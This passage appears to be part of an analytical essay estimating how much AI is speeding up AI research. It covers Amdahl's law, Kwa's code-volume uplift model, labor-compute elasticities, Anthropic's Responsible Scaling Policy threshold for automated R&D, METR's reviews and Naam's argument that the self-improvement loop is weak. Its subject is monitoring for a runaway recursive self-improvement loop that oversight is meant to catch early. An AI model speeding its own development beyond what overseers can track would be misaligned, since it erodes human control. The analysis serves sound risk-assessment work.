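For someone who uses their time well, the overall gain is therefore at least what Amdahl's law gives and at most the coding speedup itself. Someone who spends an extra day a week on code because they enjoy it could gain less than 1.43×.

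The 40% has to be the share of time the researcher spent coding before using AI. Suppose a lab asks its staff today and finds that they spend 40% of their time coding and code four times as fast as they used to. If coding and other work go together in fixed proportions, the work they now do in an eight-hour day would take 17.6 hours without AI, 4.8 for other work and 12.8 for coding. The gain is 2.2×, but putting today's 40% into Amdahl's law would wrongly give 1.43×. A lab that knew the share both before and after could work out the elasticity. If the share had stayed at 40%, the elasticity would be 1 and the gain 1.74×.

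Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work he wouldn't otherwise spend time on. In his example, he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, so he seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before ChatGPT, they took up about 1% of his time, and the formula gives a gain of only about 5%.

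### Working backwards from the volume of code

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to infer how much more research Anthropic gets done from the eightfold rise in the code its staff merge. He was looking for the "researcher uplift", the speedup in all of a researcher's work that would be as valuable as having AI. The note is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

His simplest model treats research output as the square root of code multiplied by other work. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by √8, or 2.83 times. The estimate relies on four assumptions:

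- A line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025.
- Researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI.
- AI speeds up nothing except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Under Amdahl's law, someone who spends half their time coding could never get more than a 2× overall speedup from faster coding. Kwa gets a higher number because, in his model, extra code keeps adding value, with diminishing returns.

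He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty about it. The choice matters a lot, because the same formula would give 2.3× if researchers had spent 40% of their time coding and exactly 2× if they had spent a third. The third assumption, that AI doesn't speed up the other work, probably makes the estimate too low. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22×.

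The elasticity between coding and other work has surprisingly little effect on uplift. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who could code faster would move most of their time to other work and code for only 17% of the week. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, and their uplift would be 2.75×. At an elasticity of 2, they would code for 83% of the week and need to code only 4.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.91×. A lower elasticity implies a larger coding speedup but reduces the benefit of any given speedup. These two effects nearly cancel here because the increase in code is close to e², or about 7.4. The elasticity would matter more for a much larger or smaller increase.

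Kwa also thinks the eightfold figure rules out a very low elasticity. At 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on it.

A more realistic version separates low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, from high-stakes code, such as the system that runs a large experiment. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code by only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, and that the two kinds can't easily replace each other. If each took half of the coding time before AI, low-stakes code would now go 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times, and the uplift would be 2.49×. Raising the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% lowers the uplift from 2.66× to 2.33×.

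### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Kwa's first assumption is the weakest, because AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same work. In METR's early 2025 trial, the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a rough central value of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84× and 2.08×.

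Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI was already writing most of the code before the last two jumps, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the old ones.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Economic models already allow for extra code being worth less, but this adjustment works only if people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and people who enjoy coding with AI may keep going.

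Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agreed that an uplift of 2× was plausible but objected to inferring so much from one number. He suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6×.

A study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues provides a rough test of the method. With interactive agents, the developers wrote 8.4 times as many lines of code, which the same formula would convert to a gain of 2.9×, but they released only 1.2 times as much software. Release counts may miss a lot of value, and lab researchers do different work, but the test suggests that estimates from code volume can be far too high.

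Kwa considers about 2.5× a reasonable central estimate. That is above the 2× median that respondents to METR's spring survey gave for the value of their own work, but well below the 4× gain in Anthropic's March poll. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

### More research labor, the same number of chips

Researchers who get more done still need computing power to test their ideas. A formula like the earlier one for code and human effort, which economists call a production function, can also combine research labor (L) with computing power (K). If σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, then

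research effort = (½ × L^r + ½ × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × K. The halves again give the two inputs equal weight at the start. If computing power stays the same:

| Elasticity between labor and computing power | Research effort with 4× the labor | Research effort with 40× the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.95× |
| 1 | 2× | 6.3× |
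| 2 | 2.25× | 13.4× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor can't raise research effort beyond 2×, because the lab runs out of chips for experiments. At 1 or above, there is no limit. A fourfold increase in labor raises research effort to 1.6× at an elasticity of 0.5 and only to 2.25× at an elasticity of 2. With a fortyfold increase, the gain in research effort depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

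There are reasonable arguments for both high and low values. A team with more time to think can design experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models. But some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and the team may not be able to tell which by thinking harder.

The agents also use chips that could run experiments. If a lab takes a tenth of its experimental computing power to run the agents that make its researchers four times as productive, the gain falls from 2× to 1.9× at an elasticity of 1, and from 1.6× to about 1.5× at an elasticity of 0.5.

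### Why estimates of the elasticity conflict

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and labor from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labs use more than 1% more computing power per employee when its relative price falls by 1%, they are replacing labor with chips, and the elasticity is above 1.

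They found an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, and −0.10 when they measured it by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a lab could run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the production function above, four times the labor gives 2.3 times the research effort if the elasticity is 2.58, and no extra effort if it is zero.

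The two results conflict because computing power became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, wages made up a shrinking share of the labs' spending. Based on the price of computing power, labs appear to be replacing labor with something that is getting cheaper. Based on the price of an experiment, they appear to be spending more on something that is getting more expensive because they can't do without it. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

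The data are too limited to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They had no record of how much computing power most labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of experiments a lab could run constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

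Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

Even the first estimate depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. A value below 1 makes labor and chips complements instead of substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across all such checks. In practice, the effect of 0.89 is close to that of 1, and a fourfold gain in labor would still give 1.9 times the research effort.

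Others have assumed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing power, then tests whether its results depend on that choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity below 1, but between research tasks instead, and leaves the role of experiments for later work. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on labor and experiments inconclusive.

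### Better algorithms are only part of progress

More research effort leads to better algorithms, but part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, and algorithms start to improve twice as fast, total progress is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast.

One half is a reasonable guess for the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, though the share is uncertain. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The highest estimate of algorithmic improvement is a tenfold yearly fall in the computing power needed for the same result. The lowest is a 2.5-fold fall for frontier models and a 1.5-fold fall for small ones. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms supply 38% of progress at the 2.5-fold rate and 60% at the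 tenfold rate (comparing the logarithms of the growth rates). Doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement would then make total progress 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

Progress in algorithms may depend too much on computing power for this sum to treat the two as separate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power also drives progress in algorithms. If that is right, slower growth in computing power would also slow progress in algorithms.

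AI will also help with some algorithms more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them four times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Overall efficiency rises 1.6-fold, and by Amdahl's law it can never more than double, however much AI improves that one process. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already gets half the possible performance from a chip can only become twice as fast. An impressive burst of AI-assisted improvements could therefore stop once the easy ones had been made.

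### Anthropic and Greenblatt on what fourfold output implies

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic combined the fourfold figure from its poll with its own estimates of how much progress depends on researchers' output. It concluded that overall AI progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It added that doubling the pace through faster researchers alone would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

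Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on the card, accepts that a true fourfold gain needn't double progress, but he rejects the second claim. His formula for the pace of research, labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, has an elasticity of 1. With the same chips, four times the labor would make research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling progress would take about 5.3× the labor, rather than 40×.

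Greenblatt isn't sure of his exponents. He considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, and the choice changes the answer a lot. The table applies his method to other assumptions. The last row replaces his formula with the equal-weight production function.

| Assumptions | Progress with 4× labor | Progress with 40× labor | Labor gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor exponent 0.7, algorithms two thirds of progress | 2.1× | 9.2× | 3.7× |
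| Labor exponent 0.55, algorithms two thirds (Greenblatt's best guess) | 1.75× | 5.4× | 5.3× |
| Labor exponent 0.3, algorithms two thirds | 1.3× | 2.3× | 21× |
| Labor exponent 0.3, algorithms half | 1.3× | 2× | 39× |
| Elasticity 0.6, equal weights, algorithms two thirds | 1.5× | 2× | 40× |

Anthropic's fortyfold figure is therefore possible, but only if labor matters much less than Greenblatt thinks or a shortage of chips becomes severe as labor grows. Anthropic hasn't published the estimates behind the figure, so outsiders can't tell which of these it assumed, if either.

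The figure is also easier to defend if the faster pace has to last. Anthropic sets its threshold at roughly two years of progress in one, and points out that returns to research effort diminish over time. Labs have kept progress going partly by growing. Suppose research effort normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and the quality of algorithms depends on all the research effort so far. If this year's progress takes one unit of effort and next year's would take 2.5, doing both this year takes 3.5 units, not two. With Greenblatt's exponent, that means nearly ten times the labor. Training compute would still grow at its usual rate, so to make up for it, algorithms would have to advance by two and a half years in one, which takes about 25 times the labor. Greenblatt deliberately left out diminishing returns and calculated the speed of progress at one moment, so he and Anthropic may partly be answering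 different questions.

The best argument for Greenblatt's view is the sheer size of a fortyfold gain. Researchers working 40 times as fast would do most of a year's work every week. They could put months' worth of planning into each experiment, find ways to test ideas with less compute and get more out of every chip. It is hard to believe that this would only double the pace of AI progress, even with no new chips. Greenblatt says that progress also doubles at around an eightfold gain in the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic uses a much less worrying model to make decisions, he thinks it should publish that model or let outsiders review it privately.

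He also offers a more innocent explanation. If people mostly answered the poll with their general impressions, "fortyfold" might just be the score Anthropic expects in such a poll when progress has really doubled. The two sides would then disagree much less about how research works, but outsiders would learn very little from the fourfold figure.

Taken at face value, the dispute is about the elasticity of progress to researcher output, the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers get 1% more done with the same number of chips. If this elasticity is constant, Anthropic's claim that a 40-fold increase in output doubles the speed of progress implies an elasticity of about 0.19, so a fourfold increase would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 times for the same fourfold increase implies an elasticity of about 0.4.

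Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree much less about how fast progress was in April 2026. Greenblatt guesses that the labor gain was 1.55×, which makes progress about 1.2 times as fast in his model. This is close to Anthropic's implied 1.3× because he combines a smaller gain with a larger effect on progress. But he thinks labor needs to rise only another 3.4-fold (5.3 ÷ 1.55) to double the pace of progress, while Anthropic thinks it needs to rise tenfold.

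Kwa also used Greenblatt's exponents but left out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, so in his note an uplift of about 3.5× is enough to double the rate of algorithmic progress. His central uplift estimate of 2.5× would make algorithms improve about 1.65 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

He also warns that Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. By his figures, computing power is tripling every year, which alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5×, research effort would be 5.1 times today's level, though AI's contribution alone would not quite have doubled it. Diminishing returns would offset some of that increase, but progress could still be much faster than the threshold suggests.

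### How a lab could measure the missing number

Anthropic could let outsiders check its estimate without publishing it. For its February 2026 risk report, it privately gave METR some results from its monitoring for faster AI research and a list of its survey questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The most direct test would be for a lab to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary how much AI labor each team gets instead of how many people.

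Their suggestion that would be easiest to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would show roughly how much each input matters, but would be less useful for finding out how soon a shortage of chips becomes severe. If researchers and computing power have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate them better, because the gains are then 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold. However, no manager has ever seen a team grow that much while its chips stayed the same.

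## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

These calculations need numbers that nobody outside the labs has. A more direct test is to check whether models' capabilities are improving faster than before, which should eventually happen if AI makes research much faster.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses this test mainly to rule out a large speedup from AI. It reasons that if capabilities aren't improving faster overall, AI can't be speeding up progress much. A faster pace needs more investigation, because it could also come from more staff, better tools or more computing power.

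A steady pace of AI progress doesn't prove that AI isn't helping, because research tends to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Chip density rose fairly steadily for decades even as the work behind it grew. AI could likewise be helping labs a lot while only keeping progress at its old pace.

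The effects also take time to appear, because a research idea has to be tested in experiments and used in a training run before it can raise a model's scores. By then, many benchmarks may be too easy to show the improvement.

### Combining many benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this last problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale. Similarly, schools can compare students who sat different exams if enough other students took both, because the exam those students did worse on was probably harder.

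Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after that date as before it.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line started. When it started at Opus 4.5, the pace went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. When it started at Opus 4.6, the pace went from 15.7 to 67.4, but that line relied on little more than one new model. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain.

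Rates measured over short periods can be misleading even when the long-run trend is steady. In Epoch AI's public data, the best score rose by 6 points in the three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, or about 23 points a year. Over the next three and a half months it rose by only 2 points, or about 7 a year. The trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

### The speedup of 2024

The best ECI scores began rising nearly twice as fast in about April 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025, so coding agents can't have caused the speedup. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues from anecdotal evidence that the speedup came at least 18 months before coding tools made lab researchers faster.

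Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a better explanation for the acceleration. Their best scores have risen at a steady rate since September 2024, while other models have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted scores on four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the main cause.

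A speedup of this kind may not last. Popst suggests that labs are rapidly expanding expensive training methods that they had hardly used before. A lab can increase the computing power it uses for a new method tenfold by raising the method's share from 1% to 10% of the lab's total. Unless the lab gets more chips, a second tenfold increase would take all of its computing power.

The pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024, before AI could have helped much, so not every speedup should be credited to AI. Progress in 2026 has to be faster than the 2024 trend to be evidence that AI is speeding up research.

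Another measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

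This measure can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a model that could do 20-hour tasks might score about the same as one that could do 200-hour tasks.

### When a doubling counts

A model crosses the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy if it can replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling the pace.

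The increase counts toward Anthropic's threshold only if it comes from AI. A lab that doubled its pace by hiring people and buying chips would not cross the threshold, because Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The company wants the threshold to serve as a warning early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

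The AECI covers only the first part of the assessment. Anthropic then has to decide what caused any increase and whether it will continue. For Mythos Preview, it gave the most weight to the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model could double the pace of progress without being able to replace many senior staff, because so many talented people and so much computing power already go into improving models. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

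### What caused the Mythos Preview jump

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared its newest models with the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error.

Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the trend but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

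- The people behind the main advances said they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time.
- Earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so the jump couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research.
- A fourfold gain in personal productivity wouldn't, by Anthropic's estimates, double the pace of progress.
- Early claims of large gains due to AI "have not held up".

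The last reason refers to discoveries that staff credited to Mythos Preview in its first weeks. In some cases, it turned out that the model had carried out a person's approach. Anthropic doesn't identify these discoveries. They show that staff overestimated some of the model's individual contributions, but they are weaker evidence about how much it helped with ordinary work.

The interviews could also miss this kind of help. A researcher may correctly say that a person had the crucial idea, even though AI fixed the code and ran extra experiments. In February, Amodei estimated a speedup of 15% to 20%, which would cut a year's work to a little over ten months even if no one could credit AI with a discovery.

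One test gave some support to Anthropic's judgment that Mythos Preview still fell short as a researcher. An external partner gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, build and test those four. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, didn't test them enough and was too confident in its conclusions. The task was also easier to check than much AI research.

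### Later estimates approach two

Anthropic's later estimates moved closer to the threshold. The public version of its August risk report gave AI's speedup as less than two, but Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That minimum is below a doubling but doesn't rule one out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times.

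On 5 November, METR published its own estimate that AI progress was now about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview card | 1.86× to 4.3× on the AECI, with AI not the main cause |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2× from AI |
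| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5× |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7× |
| November | METR | 1.9× on the AECI (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |

These figures don't form a single series, because some cover progress from all causes and the August one covers only AI's contribution.

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

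Inside data includes unreleased models, which is a good reason to trust it over public scores, but those models can also distort a trend. When scores rise 14 points a year, dating a model three months earlier makes it look 3.5 points further ahead of the trend. Someone who dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of training would find an acceleration even if progress hadn't sped up.

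The result also depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

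One company's progress can also speed up when the industry's doesn't. If Anthropic was behind its rivals and caught up, its scores would have risen faster than the best score across the industry. This could explain some of the difference between the AECI trend and Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year.

METR also cautioned that its index favors tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR's team disagreed about some of this, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

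### How much of the doubling came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

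If the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which isn't a doubling due to AI on the strictest reading of Anthropic's policy. With the same 80% share, AI has made progress 2.1 times as fast if the pace has tripled, and 1.2 times as fast if the pace is 1.3 times the original. METR's range therefore includes values both above and below a doubling due to AI.

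METR leaned toward thinking that Anthropic's warning was late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that by her reading of the review and Anthropic's policy, the company had already reached "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands in relation to the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

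An AI contribution of 1.7 times would be well above Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.2 for April. He had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. AI's help may have grown quickly since April, his model may have underestimated the effect of faster researchers on AI progress, or METR may have credited AI with too much of the speedup. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations.

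### Naam's argument that the feedback loop is weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, but he didn't see progress speeding up as a result. In his September 2026 post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies.

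The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the argument that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI speeds up the next one by less. The post adds that keeping progress accelerating would take exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet that the pace had increased.

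Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This reading is disputable, since OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates were generally rising. But the agents still often needed help with longer tasks, which supports his broader point about short pieces of work.

His claim about the pace was reasonable given the data that was public in September. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had similarly concluded that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's later report is evidence that this conclusion doesn't apply to Anthropic's internal models. But Noahpinion points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on unpublished data, so readers have to guess how much of the report to believe.

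### Delays and rising difficulty

One reply to Naam is that he looked too early. Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the three unreleased models finished training five to eight months later, so public scores in early September could reflect little of the work Mythos Preview had helped with. A delayed effect fits this timing and can explain why the speedup grew, but not why it began, because METR found that scores had begun to rise faster in October 2025, before anyone was using Mythos Preview.

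Another reply is that AI's help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research. Suppose a 14-point gain takes 1.5 times as much research effort this year as last year, but a lab's larger staff and extra chips supply only 1.25 times as much. Without AI, the lab would gain about 11.7 points this year. If AI makes the same people and chips 1.2 times as productive, the lab gains 14 points again. The trend hasn't changed, even though AI has made progress 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

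The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more in research spending. They concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This helps explain how AI could contribute a lot while the trend stayed steady, but it also supports Naam's view that diminishing returns make a runaway loop less likely.

This reply is weak because it can explain almost any trend. Someone who believes in a large speedup can attribute fast progress to AI's help and steady progress to research having become harder. To test the idea, a lab would have to measure how much effort each unit of progress takes, including the work of its AI agents.

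Naam and METR also disagree less than they seem to, because a loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress faster. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads directly to another that is r times as large. If r is less than 1, the extra gains get smaller each time and the pace settles at a higher level. The total gain is then 1 + r + r² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − r), times the original improvement. The loop sustains itself only if r reaches 1.

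A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central guesses imply that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would require an r of about 0.4. The loop would then have to become only 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. One year of faster progress isn't enough to determine r, because the pace may still be changing, and r may itself change as AI takes over more of the research.

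## What the reports should change in a timeline forecast

A report should change a forecast only to the extent that the report is more likely if transformative AI is near than if it is far off. If lab staff would make the same report in both cases, it isn't evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, even if it is true.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 3. To update on a report, the forecaster multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if transformative AI will arrive within five years divided by the probability of the report if it won't. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%, while a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast at 25%.

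### Weighing three reports

The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Report from a lab researcher in late 2026 | Probability if near | Probability if far | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI writes most of my code" | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 26% |
| "My output is four times higher" | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| "This project finished in a third of the time, by a measure fixed in advance" | 40% | 10% | 4 | 57% |

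Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, so Anthropic's researchers would report that AI speeds up their work whether transformative AI was two years away or twenty. The same report would have been stronger evidence about timelines in early 2025, when Claude wrote very little of that code.

A fourfold gain in output is less likely if AI helps only a little. But people may also report a fourfold gain because they are thinking only of their coding, or because the work now feels easier, and they are about as likely to make those mistakes whether AI helps a little or a lot.

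Agreement among many people is weaker evidence than it seems. If 130 answers were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would multiply the odds by about 10²³, which is absurd. The people in Anthropic's poll used the same model, answered the same question and may have made the same mistake, so the poll is only slightly stronger evidence than one careful answer. Asking the same question at another lab would add more evidence.

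The report about the project would deserve the most weight. Nobody could redefine success afterwards to favor the AI, and the time would include failed runs, waiting and deciding what to do next. It would still need a fair comparison, such as similar projects randomly assigned to go without AI. The report could also mislead if the lab chose which project to announce after seeing the results. If 5% of projects finish in a third of the planned time regardless of AI, a lab with 20 projects has a 64% chance of at least one such success. To avoid this problem, the lab would have to name the project in advance or publish all 20 results.

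Anthropic has published two results that come fairly close. With each new model, it asks Claude to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure. The test measures what Claude can do on a task that suits it, and a lab's model could do very well on it without the lab finishing its own projects much sooner.

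The other result comes from work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

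A survey can also ask about a concrete trade. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and one median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents effectively make the team 1.67 times as large. The true value could be higher if people were reluctant to give up colleagues. But Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research post that adding people is much less useful than making the same people faster, so the equivalent speedup would be smaller than 1.67.

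How far a report should move someone also depends on what they already believed, so two people can reasonably react differently to the same report. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. But thezvi updated only slightly, because people inside the labs had been saying for months that their private information was alarming.

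### The level of the speedup and its trend

A report that AI progress is now 1.3 times as fast doesn't establish that the multiplier will stay at 1.3. As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose transformative AI is six years away at the pace researchers would manage today without AI help. With a constant multiplier of 1.3, those six years of progress would take 6 ÷ 1.3, or about 4.6 years.

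Now suppose the excess over 1 starts at 0.3 and doubles every year. The multiplier reaches 1.6 after one year, 2.2 after two and 3.4 after three. The time needed, T, satisfies

T + 0.3 × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2 = 6

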